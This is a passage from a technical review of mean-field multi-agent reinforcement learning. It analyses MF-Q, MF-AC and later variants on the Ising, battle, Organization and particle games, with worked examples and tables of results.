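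MF-Q copes because it fits the reward directly to the agent's own action and the mean action, and here these determine the sum:

x = a_i + (N − 1) × (average choice of the others)

Here a_i is the integer that agent i chose. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which reuses all three test problems, describes the mean-field structure of the squeeze as exact in the limit of infinitely many agents, but it is exact for any number of agents if N is known. N must be known because an average choice of 4.5 gives a nearly perfect sum with 100 agents and one that is far too large with 500. The experiments met this condition by training separately for each N.

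The task requires only the sum of the other agents' actions, so the mean action contains far more information than necessary. The 99 other agents can produce about 3.9 × 10^12 different vectors of action counts but only 892 different sums.

All agents in MF-Q share one Q-network, so if they also had the same input, they would all have the same best action. With 1,000 agents, the reward would then be 0 if they all chose 0 and 0.12 if they all chose 1. The reward is highest when about 445 agents choose 1 and the others choose 0. Yang and colleagues therefore also give the network an agent embedding, a learned vector that identifies the agent it is choosing for. In MF-AC, the critic takes the embedding and each agent has its own actor, so the input length stays fixed while the number of parameters grows in proportion to N.

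The squeeze game lasts one step and has no state, so once the mean action is known there is nothing left to compress. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds states to the game, giving each agent a local state with four possible values and making the reward depend on the average state. It tests this version with 8 and 50 agents.

### The Ising model

In the Ising model, atoms on a grid each have a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to align. Yang and colleagues turned a 20 × 20 grid into a game with 400 agents. Each agent chooses a spin and receives the reward

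r_i = (λ/2) Σ_k a_i a_k

where the sum runs over its nearest neighbours and λ sets the strength of the interaction. With four neighbours and λ = 1, the possible rewards are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. These are the rewards of the nine-agent example in the previous section, so this is the same game on a larger grid.

The agents did not know the formula and had to learn from rewards. Yang and colleagues' published code uses a table for this problem. Each agent again needs only ten entries, although the grid has 2^400 (about 2.6 × 10^120) joint actions.

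Physicists measure order in the Ising model by the difference between the numbers of up and down spins, divided by the number of atoms, which is 1 when all spins agree and close to 0 when they are random. At low temperatures the spins align, and above a critical temperature the order breaks down. Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q with a Monte Carlo simulation, a standard method that flips randomly chosen spins with a probability that depends on how much the flip would change the energy. The two curves of order against temperature almost coincided, and both showed the transition at a temperature of about 1.2. At 0.9 the spins were mostly aligned, at 1.2 patches of opposite spins formed, and at a higher temperature the pattern was random.

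Textbook mean-field theory gets this transition wrong, so the agreement is not a success for that theory. The theory replaces an atom's neighbours with the average spin of the whole grid. The previous section applied it to this reward with λ = 1 and found that order survives at temperatures up to 2. The exact limit is about 1.13. An interactive simulation by TU Graz gives the critical temperature of the standard model as 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269. An agent that follows a Boltzmann policy on the reward above responds to its neighbours half as strongly as an atom in the standard model, which halves that figure. Yang and colleagues do not state their λ, but if it was 1, their transition at 1.2 is close to the exact value and far from the textbook value of 2.

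MF-Q does better than the textbook theory because it averages over the agent's own few neighbours rather than the whole grid. The reward is pairwise, so this average loses no information. The remaining error comes from timing, because the table uses the neighbours' mean action from the previous step. This may partly explain why the gap between the learned values and the rewards was larger near the transition, where spins flip often. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to randomness in the system.

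The Ising model is a weak test of scaling. Each agent has four neighbours whether the grid holds 400 agents or four million, so the problem each agent faces does not grow. A table that listed the four neighbours' actions separately, without averaging them, would need only 2 × 2^4 = 32 entries.

### The battle game

The battle game is the only one of the three problems in which the situation changes over time. It runs on MAgent, a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents. Two armies of 64 agents fight on a 40 × 40 grid, and at each step an agent can move or attack a nearby cell. An agent earns a reward of 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for attacking one. It loses 0.1 for attacking an empty cell, 0.1 for being attacked or killed, and 0.005 for every move.

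Yang and colleagues trained four methods for 2,000 rounds each, with each army fighting a version of itself. They then had the trained armies fight each other for another 2,000 rounds. MF-Q beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat an ordinary actor-critic in which each agent learns alone. But independent Q-learning clearly beat MF-AC. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

MF-AC's defeat means that the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more here than using the mean action. Yang and colleagues suggest that Q-learning benefits from reusing old experience in random order, which stabilizes learning, and perhaps from its tendency to overestimate values.

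Wu reran the open-source code for *Test result*, a report from a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. After 1,599 rounds of training per method, MF-Q again ranked first, followed by independent Q-learning, MF-AC and the ordinary actor-critic. The 2018 paper describes only one training run per method, so this rerun makes it less likely that the original ranking was an accident. Independent Q-learning is a modest baseline by later standards, however. In tests reported in *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026), with 64 agents a side, it won none of its battles against a pretrained opponent, while SCoUT's agents, which learn to send each other messages, won all of theirs.

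#### What an agent sees in the battle

The appendix of the 2018 paper lists learning rates and buffer sizes for the battle but not the networks' inputs, though most of that information is available from the platform and the code. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes agents with a detailed local view and, optionally, some global information. In the current version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Battle*, the view is a square of 13 × 13 cells, with five numbers per cell recording obstacles and the presence and health of each army's agents. The view therefore contains 845 numbers, however many agents are on the map.

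The optional global information is a "minimap", which the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* describes as two coarse density maps, one per army, added to the view together with the agent's own position. It is not clear whether the 2018 experiments used the minimap, but it also has a fixed size, so it does not affect how the input grows with the number of agents.

The platform's full state does grow with the number of agents. It records five numbers for every cell of the map, or 8,000 for a 40 × 40 grid. Larger armies need larger maps. Vora and colleagues use about 25 cells for each agent in an army, so at their map sizes the state grows in proportion to N.

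In the battle game, MF-Q does not appear to have used the global state s. *Pytorch Version for Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by a programmer under the name deligentfool, rewrites the battle code for a newer software library. Its Q-network takes a mean action and agent i's own observation o_i, which consists of the agent's view and a short list of its features. The network therefore computes Q_i(o_i, a_i, ā_i) instead of Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i).

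The mean action in this code also differs from the one in the derivation. It covers the whole army instead of the nearest agents, which Wu also notes about the open-source code, whereas *Mean-Field Diffuser* classifies the battle's interactions as local. It also comes from the previous step, even in the stored training data, so the Q-function never receives the other agents' current actions. Its input is the same as an independent learner's, plus the share of its army that took each available action one step earlier. Those shares could still be useful. For example, if many comrades attacked in the previous step, the fighting has begun, which an agent at the rear cannot see. But if the original code works the same way, MF-Q's win over independent Q-learning shows the value of one extra observation and provides little evidence about replacing the joint action in a critic.

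The effect on MF-AC is smaller still. In deligentfool's code, the value network, not the actor, takes the mean action as input. The algorithm subtracts the value network's estimate from the reward an agent goes on to collect. Because this estimate does not depend on the agent's current action, subtracting it makes the learning signal less noisy but barely changes its average direction.

#### The missing comparison

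Yang and colleagues left MADDPG and MAAC out of the battle game because agents die during play, and a critic that concatenates every agent's input needs a fixed number of agents. They add that MAAC had already failed with hundreds of agents in the Gaussian Squeeze task. The mean action avoids this problem because its length does not depend on how many agents are alive, but it does not include the number of survivors.

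The practical obstacle could have been overcome, since a critic can keep a dead agent's place in its input and fill it with zeros. With views of the current size, one army's observations would then take up 64 × 845 = 54,080 numbers. No other method in the three experiments took a joint observation as input, so only such a critic could have shown how much difficulty the growth of the state causes.

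## An organization of up to 100 workers: what the neighbours' average leaves out

A study by He and colleagues isolated what happens when an agent's reward depends on agents outside its neighbourhood, which the 2018 experiments did not do. They used a game where every agent's action matters to everyone, and compared the mean action with a summary that loses no information when agents are exchangeable.

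### The Organization game

He, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) introduced the game in *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards*. The agents are workers in a business, and at each step every worker chooses self, balance or group. Group earns the organization r, and self earns the worker βr, where β is greater than 1. Balance earns a total between r and βr, which the worker and the organization split.

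The organization's financial health has five levels, from very low to very high. It rises by one level if more workers choose group than self, or by two if all choose group. It falls by one if more choose self and stays the same if the numbers are equal. Each worker receives its own reward, the group reward, and a bonus equal to a fraction of the previous step's total reward. At the lowest level, every worker receives a penalty.

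Workers observe the financial level only through orders, which are meager (at the two lowest levels), several (at the next two) or many (at the highest). Each worker also gets a noisy report of what the others did. In the 2020 experiments, this report was correct with probability 0.8.

Working for the organization all the time is not the best policy. According to the 2020 paper, with two workers, always choosing group has a value of 132, always choosing balance 198 and the optimal policy 226.9. Under the optimal policy, everyone chooses group when orders are meager and self when orders are many. When orders are several, the workers on group should outnumber those on self by exactly one. With 100 workers, that means 50 on group, 49 on self and one on balance, which takes a lot of coordination.

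The state is small, though, with five levels of financial health whether the organization employs four people or 100, and all workers see the same signal about orders. The game therefore tests ways to compress the joint action, but not ways to handle a growing joint observation.

### Four workers in a ring

He and colleagues begin with an example on paper, a single round with four workers in a ring. Each worker interacts with the two beside it and not with the one opposite. A pairwise factorisation splits the team's value into one term for each adjacent pair:

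Q = q_12 + q_23 + q_34 + q_41

Here q_12 depends on the actions a_1 and a_2 of workers 1 and 2, and so on round the ring. Each term contains the two workers' own rewards plus the group reward for that pair's actions alone. To find the joint action with the highest sum, He and colleagues eliminate one worker at a time. For every combination of a_1 and a_3, they find the best a_4 and record its value. They then eliminate a_3 and a_2 in the same way and choose a_1 last. The joint actions (self, group, group, group) and (group, self, self, group) tie for the highest total reward, 12.

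The organization does better when every term contains the group reward for all four workers. The same procedure then arrives at (self, balance, group, group), which earns 13.

If worker 2 moves from group to balance, (self, group, group, group) becomes (self, balance, group, group). Two workers on group still outnumber one on self, so the vote has the same result, and worker 2 now earns something too. The pairwise terms miss this because they replace the one vote with four small ones. In the term for workers 1 and 2, self now outnumbers group one to zero, so that term counts a defeat for the organization even though it did not lose the actual vote.

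He and colleagues also try a version closer to MF-Q, in which each worker responds to the mean action of its two neighbours. The Nash equilibrium of that game is (self, group, self, group), again with a total of 12.

Both versions hide the worker opposite and split the vote into smaller pieces, so we can't tell from this example which change causes the missing point. The larger experiment lets us distinguish the two effects.

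### Counting everyone

The alternative is to record how many workers chose each action across the whole organization. He and colleagues call this vector of counts a configuration. If two workers choose self and two choose group, the configuration is (2, 2, 0), with the last entry for balance. In this game, the rewards, the changes in financial health and the workers' observations all depend on the others' actions only through the counts. Two joint actions with the same counts therefore have the same Q-value, and

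Q_0(o, a_0, a_−0) = Q_0(o, a_0, C)

holds exactly. Here o is worker 0's observation, a_0 its own action, a_−0 the list of everyone else's actions and C their configuration. The derivation needs neither pairs nor a smooth function, only exchangeable agents. With 99 colleagues and three actions, there are 5,050 configurations and about 1.7 × 10^47 joint actions.

A worker that sees its colleagues' actions through noise has to estimate the configuration. In interactive advantage actor-critic (IA2C), one of the two algorithms in the study, each worker assigns probabilities to a short list of candidate policies for every colleague and updates these beliefs after each noisy report. With five candidates, as in the 2020 experiments, a single joint belief about 99 colleagues would need 5^99 entries, about 1.6 × 10^69. He and colleagues assume that the workers' policies are independent given the state,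 which lets each worker keep 99 separate lists of five.

To turn these lists into probabilities for configurations, the algorithm adds colleagues one at a time, starting from an empty configuration with probability 1. For each configuration reached so far and each action the next colleague might take, it adds one to that action's count and multiplies the configuration's probability by the action's probability. After the last colleague, it has the probability of every possible configuration. The work grows only polynomially with the number of colleagues.

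The same group later dropped the candidate policies. In *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability*, He, Doshi and Banerjee (2022) estimate one set of action probabilities for the whole population (a Dirichlet-multinomial model) and show that its predictions get more accurate as agents are added. But their *Robust Individualistic Learning in Many-Agent Systems* reports that training with this model has high variance. In a state with a single best action, the model cannot give that action a probability of one, and early predictions vary widely because they rest on few observations. The paper replaces the explicit estimate in the critic with a learned summary.

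That work also uses an open version of the game, described in *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems* (2023), in which employees may resign and a manager may hire staff or dismiss the latest recruit. When the headcount changes, the counts still record how many people work there, but the mean action does not.

### Five shapes of organization

For the main experiment, He and colleagues built both summaries, the counts and the mean action, into IA2C and MADDPG and trained organizations of 27 to 100 workers. The counts covered all workers, while the mean action covered a worker's neighbours in one of five graphs: a fully connected one, a tree like a chain of command, a lattice, a circle, and a star like a parent company with subsidiaries. The graph determines only which colleagues enter the mean action. Rewards and finances depend on the whole workforce, so the best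 achievable value is the same for all five graphs.

IA2C and MADDPG converged to policies of the same value, so one figure per summary is enough:

| Workers | Counts | Mean action, everyone | Circle | Lattice | Star | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3,180 | 3,180 | 2,700 | 2,820 | 1,740 | 1,620 |
| 40 | 4,710 | 4,710 | 3,960 | 3,840 | 2,520 | 2,400 |
| 60 | 7,110 | 7,110 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,720 | 3,600 |
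| 80 | 9,510 | 9,510 | 7,920 | 7,650 | 4,920 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 11,910 | 11,910 | 9,960 | 9,450 | 6,120 | 6,000 |

The counts always led to the optimal policy, and so did the mean action when everyone was a neighbour. With 100 workers, the mean action reached 84% of the optimum on the circle, 79% on the lattice, 51% on the star and 50% on the tree. He and colleagues attribute the poor results on the star and the tree to their many neighbourhoods of only two agents, where the two have to coordinate without knowing what happens elsewhere.

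The value on the tree is exactly 60 per worker at every size, and the value on the star is always exactly 120 higher. One explanation that fits the whole table is that each worker contributes 60, each worker on self adds 120, and each worker on balance adds 30 while there are several orders. For 100 workers, the optimal split of 49 on self and one on balance gives 6,000 + 5,880 + 30 = 11,910. A circle of three-worker neighbourhoods allows one worker in three to be on self, which gives 6,000 + 33 × 120 = 9,960. One worker on self gives the star's 6,120, and none gives the tree's 6,000.

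On this reading, workers with a limited view choose group more often than necessary. The whole organization needs only one more worker choosing group than self for a group majority, but each small neighbourhood provides its own surplus. In a neighbourhood of three, two must choose group so that one can choose self. In a neighbourhood of two, both must choose group, since one worker on each side is a tie. Because this excess recurs in every neighbourhood, the gap grows in proportion to the workforce.

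The mean action did train faster, needing 43.35% fewer episodes to converge than the counts, averaged over all graphs and sizes. He and colleagues present this as a trade-off against the worse policies. The average is hard to interpret because the mean action converged to a worse policy in four of the five graphs, and they found the fully connected graph, where it reached the optimum, among the slowest to train.

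### Which loss the table measures

The average of the neighbours' actions can leave out the actions of agents outside the neighbourhood, effects that no average of pairwise terms can express, and which agent took which action. The fully connected column lets us distinguish these three omissions.

The game certainly has effects that are not pairwise. If the value were an average of pair terms, each colleague who moved from self to group would change it by the same amount, but under the majority rule only the colleagues who tip the vote make a difference. Even so, the mean action matched the counts at all five sizes once it covered everyone. As in the Gaussian squeeze, a critic trained on returns with a fixed number of agents can learn such a rule from the shares. Losing the information about who did what cannot have hurt either, because the workers are exchangeable. The whole gap therefore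 comes from leaving out the colleagues outside the neighbourhood.

The gap was also avoidable, because a mean action has three entries whether it averages over two colleagues or all 99. Using a small neighbourhood therefore doesn't shrink the critic's input, and it makes sense only if distant agents have little effect or their actions can't be observed.

### One average for each type of agent

Averaging the neighbours' actions discards who did what, which matters when neighbours differ in their effect. In a small example from Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, an agent chooses to spin up or down. It loses 2 if its spin matches both its right and lower neighbours. Otherwise, it earns 2 if its spin matches both its left and upper neighbours, and nothing if it doesn't.

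Suppose the left and upper neighbours spin up and the other two spin down. Up then gets a reward of 2 and down gets −2. If all four neighbours reverse, so do the rewards. But two of the four neighbours spin up in both arrangements, so the mean action is the same. If the first arrangement occurs twice and the second once, a plain MF-Q agent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its estimate for up from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.38. In the third round it wrongly chooses up again, and the estimate drops to 0.142. If the pattern continues, the average reward is 0.67 for up and −0.67 for down, so the agent keeps choosing up and is wrong a third of the time.

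With one mean action for the left and upper neighbours and another for the right and lower ones, the two arrangements have separate entries in the table. In the third round the agent sees the second arrangement for the first time, so both estimates are zero and it can only guess, although Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues count this round as a correct choice for the method. After that it can get both arrangements right.

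The multi-type version of MF-Q groups agents by type. Sometimes the types are known in advance, as with teams. If they are not, the algorithm stores each agent's recent actions and uses k-means, a method that groups similar items, to sort the agents into clusters. It repeats the sorting as play goes on.

The user chooses the number of types. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues argue that adding types brings the approximation closer to the exact Q-function with no risk of overfitting, and that the only drawback is more computation. One type per agent is exact, but the input is then the full joint action, which the mean action was meant to replace. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that an agent tracking κ neighbours individually, including their states, needs a table with (|S||A|)^(κ+1) entries. With ten places,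 five actions and ten neighbours, that is about 4.9 × 10^18 entries.

In the main test, four teams of 72 agents fought on one battlefield. Each team earned 100 for killing a member of its favoured opponent and 80 or 90 for killing others, so it mattered which team an agent was fighting. Each algorithm first trained for 2,000 episodes against clones of itself with slightly different rewards. Then the multi-type method, MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning each controlled one team in 1,000 games, and the multi-type method won 60% of them. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) also gives allies and enemies as a case where a single average is undesirable.

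In a predator-prey game with two teams of 45 predators against two teams of 90 prey, the algorithm had to infer the agents' types. For the first 600 training episodes, before the agents had developed distinct behaviour, the multi-type method did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. It won the most games in the end, but a smaller share than in the battle. Clustering should be easy here, because predators mostly attack and prey mostly move. Agents that act alike but differ in their effects would be much harder to separate by their actions.

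### Groups that change during play

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that dependence on actions alone in *Bi-level Mean Field*. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each agent's state, observation and action into a short vector. Training favours vectors that let a decoder recover the state and action and that help predict the value of the next state. At regular intervals, k-means groups the agents by these vectors.

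The critic then takes as input the mean action of an agent's neighbours within its own group and a weighted average of the other groups' mean actions. An attention mechanism sets the weights by estimating how much each group matters. The critic's input therefore stays the same length however many groups there are, whereas the multi-type method adds a mean action for each type. But the weighted average again mixes the actions of different groups.

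The theory does not show that this is more accurate. Zheng and colleagues prove that the error lies in [−2K, 2K] for a K-smooth Q-function, which is no tighter than the bound for a plain mean action. The case for the method is therefore experimental. In a battle between two teams of 64, it earned 397 on average, against 318 for MF-AC and 174 for MF-Q. They then ran the trained agents in larger battles without further training:

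| Agents in the battle | Independent Q | MF-Q | Actor-critic | MF-AC | Bi-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 187 | 174 | 306 | 318 | 397 |
| 288 | 138 | 92 | 566 | 551 | 613 |
| 512 | 428 | 176 | 964 | 1,019 | 1,189 |

Only the result at 128 agents is clear. At 512 agents, the bi-level score had a standard deviation of 348 over three random seeds, twice its lead over MF-AC. The table also reverses the 2018 ranking, in which MF-Q beat everything and independent Q-learning beat MF-AC. Here both actor-critic methods beat both kinds of Q-learning, and MF-Q came last at every size. The choice of baseline can evidently matter as much as the choice of average.

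Zheng and colleagues compared the usual one-step-old mean action with a version that removes the delay. The final rewards differed by about 1%, so the delay does little harm in this game. On a firefighting task, they also compared their bi-level method with GAT-MF, which weights neighbours by attention over pairs of agents. Attention between groups has far fewer pairs to process, and the bi-level method used 31.3% less time and 15.9% less memory.

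### Weights in place of groups

*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps a single average but weights the neighbours. To find the weight of neighbour k, an agent first computes its policy from the ordinary mean action, then recomputes it with neighbour k's action in place of the mean. The neighbour's weight increases with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. The method adds a small constant ε to every divergence, and a very large ε would bring back the plain average.

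Suppose three neighbours moved and one attacked. The agent would move with probability 0.8 given the plain average of their actions, 0.9 if all four had moved and 0.2 if all four had attacked. The divergence is 0.04 for each neighbour that moved and 0.83 for the attacker. Leaving out ε, the attacker's weight is 0.86, compared with 0.25 in the plain average.

In this formula, the weight depends on the neighbour's action, not its identity. Two neighbours that took the same action always get the same weight, so the weighted average cannot distinguish the two arrangements in the spin example. An agent could calculate the weighted average from its state and the plain mean action, so the method adds no information about the neighbours. If it helps, it does so by making rare but important actions stand out, which a network might otherwise have to learn to do.

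In the battle game, after training with 64 agents a side, the causal method beat MF-Q, independent Q-learning and a version of MF-Q with attention weights. Random weights did worse than the plain average, so the gain came from the method's particular weights. The causal agents trained at 64 a side also fought in larger armies. At 100 a side, they won nearly 100% of battles against MF-Q agents trained at that size. At 400 a side, they won 32% against MF-Q agents trained with 400, so training at full size was still an advantage there. MF-Q agents trained with 64 a side did worst in larger armies.

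In these battles, each agent's observation stays the same length as the armies grow, so a network trained with 64 agents can control 400. The paper also reports a chase in the multi-agent particle games, with 20 predators, 40 prey and 20 obstacles. Against prey controlled by MF-Q, predators earned 6.68 per step with causal weights and 6.05 with attention weights. But this test used only the number of agents from training, because the input size in the particle games changes with the number of agents.

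## Particle games with full observation: the joint observation stays in the input

In the particle games, each agent's observation lists the other agents, and averaging the neighbours' actions does not shorten that list. Long and colleagues tested mean-field learning on three particle games in which every agent observes everything, so averaging the actions does not compress most of the input.

### What the mean action does not compress

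Yang and colleagues' approximation keeps the global state s in the Q-function. They write that the number of parameters does not depend on the number of agents, but this is true only if s has a fixed length. When s is the joint observation, each additional agent lengthens the input and adds weights to the network's first layer.

Some later papers overlook the fact that the joint observation stays in the input. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, credits mean-field learning with solving the growth of the whole joint state-action space. A method can also compress the state instead of the actions. He et al. cite work on taxis by Verma, Varakantham and Lau, who counted the vehicles in each zone and could then drop the other drivers' actions without losing information.

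If the policy takes the state s or an observation that lists every other agent, its input also grows with the number of agents, and the agent still needs that input after training.

The mean action does not shrink observation histories either. When an observation does not reveal the state, two situations that call for different actions can look the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* describes two remedies, a belief state that assigns a probability to every possible state and a memory of past observations and actions. An agent with ten possible positions and five actions has 50^3 = 125,000 possible histories over three steps, and ten such agents have about 9.3 × 10^50 joint histories. The only past information in MF-Q's input is the neighbours' average action from the previous step.

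A mean-field method can give each agent its own memory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two ways to solve a model economy with very many households. In one, each household responds to current prices. In the other, each household has a recurrent memory that a network updates at every step. This memory summarizes only what that household has observed, so it does not grow with the population.

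Finally, the input does not record which neighbour takes which action. The state lists the agents' positions, and the mean action gives only the share of neighbours taking each action. According to *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, the distribution of state-action pairs is what matters for exchangeable agents, meaning the share of agents that are in a given place and take a given action. The totals for places and for actions do not determine these shares, just as the row and column totals of a table do not determine its cells.

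### The same mean action with different values

Suppose agent i has one opponent in the next cell and another too far away to reach it. Each opponent either attacks or waits, and agent i loses 1 if an attack hits it. Compare two situations in which all positions are the same and agent i stays where it is:

| | Near opponent | Far opponent | Mean action (attack, wait) | Reward of agent i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
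| Situation A | attacks | waits | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| Situation B | waits | attacks | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The state, the agent's own action and the mean action are the same in both situations, so MF-Q gives both the same estimate. If the situations occur equally often, the estimate settles at −0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in each, and more data would not reduce this error.

The error can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose agent i has a second option, taking cover, which protects it completely but reduces its reward by 0.4. Suppose also that opponents tend to repeat their last action, so the previous step is a reliable warning. MF-Q compares −0.4 for taking cover with −0.5 for the first option, and always takes cover. An agent that knew which opponent had attacked would take cover only in situation A and average −0.2 instead of −0.4.

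Separate averages for each type of agent, as in the multi-type method, would not solve this, because the two opponents are of the same type and would swap their effects on agent i if they swapped places. A neighbourhood that includes only opponents within reach would solve it, but the organization game shows the drawback of a small neighbourhood when distant agents matter.

The state and the mean action would be enough if every neighbour followed the same fixed, deterministic policy, because the positions would then determine the actions. But agents explore and change their policies during training, so the same positions can lead to different actions.

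An agent could tell the two opponents apart by weighting its neighbours with attention. But *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent needs the other agents' observations to calculate these weights. This brings the joint observation back into the input.

In some tasks a different average avoids the problem. Shou, Chen and colleagues (2022) model drivers who choose the next road at every junction in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games*. The share of all drivers who turned left would be a poor measure of congestion on any one road, so they define the mean action as the traffic flow on the road the driver has just entered, which counts only drivers on that road. A driver's state consists of the junction and the time, so no part of the input grows with the number of drivers. This works because the travel time on a road depends on the flow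 on that road. In the particle games, agents move freely on a plane, and no single number summarizes the other agents' effect in this way.

### Three games in which every agent observes everything

Long and colleagues built their games on the particle world, where agents move on a continuous plane.

In Grassland, wolves hunt sheep that run twice as fast. A sheep earns 2 for eating a grass pellet, which then reappears elsewhere. A wolf that eats a sheep earns 5, and the sheep loses 5 and drops out. Each animal has its own reward. The largest version has 24 sheep and 16 wolves.

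Adversarial Battle adapts the battle game of Yang and colleagues. Two teams of up to 16 agents compete for resources worth 1 each. Agents can also kill an opponent by colliding with it together. The victim gets a reward of -6, and the killers share a reward of 6.

In Food Collection, N agents try to occupy N food locations. The team receives 6/N for every occupied location at each step and loses 6/N for a collision. The task is the same as Lowe and colleagues' cooperative navigation except for the scaling of the rewards, and it is run here with up to 24 agents.

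During training, all three games add smaller rewards for moving closer to a target. The evaluation leaves these out.

Food Collection shows how little of the input consists of actions. The following figures count only relative positions, two numbers for each other agent and each food location, and assume five actions per agent:

| Entries in the input | 3 agents | 24 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's observation | 10 | 94 |
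| Joint observation | 30 | 2,256 |
| Joint action | 15 | 120 |
| Own action and mean action | 10 | 10 |

With 24 agents, the joint action makes up about 5% of the input to a MADDPG critic. Replacing it with the agent's own action and the mean action shortens the input from 2,376 entries to 2,266.

### Attention over agents and entities

Long and colleagues replaced MADDPG's ordinary networks with attention networks that accept any number of agents. Agent i's critic first passes the observation and action of each agent j through an encoder, f_i(o_j, a_j), which returns a vector of fixed length. It then forms a weighted sum over the other agents:

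v_i = Σ_{j≠i} α_ij f_i(o_j, a_j)

The network computes the weights α_ij by scoring how well agent j's vector matches agent i's and converting the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, two other agents with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The last layers take v_i and a vector for agent i itself, and return the Q-value. The vector v_i has the same length whether there are two other agents or 23.

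The encoder repeats this procedure inside each observation, which is a list of agents and objects. The four entity types in Grassland are the agent itself, other sheep, wolves and grass. Each type has its own small network, and an attention layer combines the entities of a type into one vector. The policy has the same structure as the encoder but without the action, so it also accepts an observation of any length. The size of each network is therefore fixed, but every agent has its own policy and critic, so the total number of weights still grows in proportion to N.

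The mean action is a special case of this sum, in which the encoder returns only the one-hot action and all weights are equal. Long and colleagues' encoder instead takes an agent's observation and action together, before any averaging. In the example with the two opponents, it can therefore learn to return 1 for an attacker next to agent i and 0 for anyone else. With equal weights, the sum is then 0.5 in situation A and 0 in situation B.

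This compression happens inside the network, so the raw input stays the same length. With 24 agents in Food Collection, every critic processes 24 observations that each describe 47 other entities. The input therefore contains 1,128 descriptions of 48 agents and food locations.

### Doubling the population

A network that accepts any number of agents can also start training in a small game. Long and colleagues trained a small population with MADDPG, copied every agent to double the population, continued training, and repeated this until they reached the target size. Each copy starts identical to its original, but the two train separately and develop different policies.

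An agent that does well in a small game is not always a good starting point for a larger one. The full method, evolutionary population curriculum (EPC), therefore keeps K sets of agents for each role, such as sheep or wolf. At each doubling, it works as follows:

1. It combines the sets in pairs, including each set with itself, which gives K(K + 1)/2 larger sets for each role.
2. It matches the larger sets for one role with those for the other and trains all the resulting games in parallel. With K = 2 and two roles, there are 3 × 3 = 9 games. Food Collection has one role and K = 3, which gives six.
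3. It keeps the K sets with the highest average reward for each role. In games with two roles, the sets earn this reward against randomly chosen opponents from the other games.

Training in Grassland started with three sheep and two wolves. The first stage lasted 100,000 episodes and each of the three doublings added 50,000, for a total of 250,000. Long and colleagues trained the from-scratch methods for the same total number of episodes, but they do not say whether this total includes the parallel games. If it does not, EPC learned from several times as much experience as those methods.

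Zhao, Li and Pajarinen, in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, criticize existing work for typically setting such schedules by hand. They also find two flaws in automatic schedules that measure difficulty by reward. The reward varies a lot between episodes, and where more agents earn more reward, these schedules can make it harder to tell which agent deserves credit.

### Mean-field learning against MADDPG

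The comparison included MADDPG with its original networks, mean-field learning, MADDPG with the attention networks, doubling without selection, and EPC. In the competitive games, agents from each method played against agents trained with EPC. Higher numbers are better, including for the sheep, which mostly lost more than they earned:

| Game | Size | MADDPG | Mean field | MADDPG with attention | Doubling only | EPC |
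|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland, wolves | 12 sheep, 8 wolves | 3.2 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| | 24 sheep, 16 wolves | 14.5 | 18.3 | 32.9 | 47.6 | 61.4 |
| Grassland, sheep | 12 sheep, 8 wolves | −52.9 | −53.6 | −42.5 | −11.4 | 3.4 |
| | 24 sheep, 16 wolves | −119.1 | −118.6 | −111.1 | −70.2 | −44.1 |
| Adversarial Battle | 8 against 8 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 65.8 |
| | 16 against 16 | −46.6 | −35.6 | 28.8 | 109.4 | 189.7 |
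| Food Collection | 3 agents | 55.1 | 42.7 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| | 6 agents | 17.0 | 3.4 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 63.7 |
| | 12 agents | 6.3 | 6.7 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| | 24 agents | 10.3 | 7.8 | 33.4 | 50.0 | 59.5 |

The table omits the Grassland game with six sheep and four wolves because the appendix lists the same reward, to four decimal places, for MADDPG's wolves and EPC's wolves. This is probably a copying error.

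In Grassland, mean-field learning and MADDPG performed similarly. The sheep's rewards differed by less than 2% at every size, and the mean-field wolves did somewhat better in the largest game. In Food Collection, mean-field learning did worse than MADDPG with three, six and 24 agents and slightly better with 12. It also did 14% to 29% worse at all three sizes of Lowe and colleagues' original predator-prey game.

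In Adversarial Battle, by contrast, the mean-field team did better than MADDPG at the largest size. It lost less heavily to EPC, and it earned 104 against a MADDPG team, while a MADDPG team earned 17 against a mean-field team. Yang and colleagues had left MADDPG out of their own battle game because agents die during play. Long and colleagues included MADDPG even though agents also die in Adversarial Battle.

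EPC came first everywhere, but by less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Its sheep earned a reward of −44.1, against −111.1 for the best sheep trained without a curriculum, which used MADDPG with attention. Long and colleagues report this as ten times the reward because they normalise scores, setting the worst method to 0 and the best to 1, which gives the sheep trained without a curriculum 0.11.

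### Two explanations for the poor results

Long and colleagues attribute the result in Food Collection to the mean-field approximation. They argue that the agents have to act on the state of the whole team, so an approximation by local interactions does not hold.

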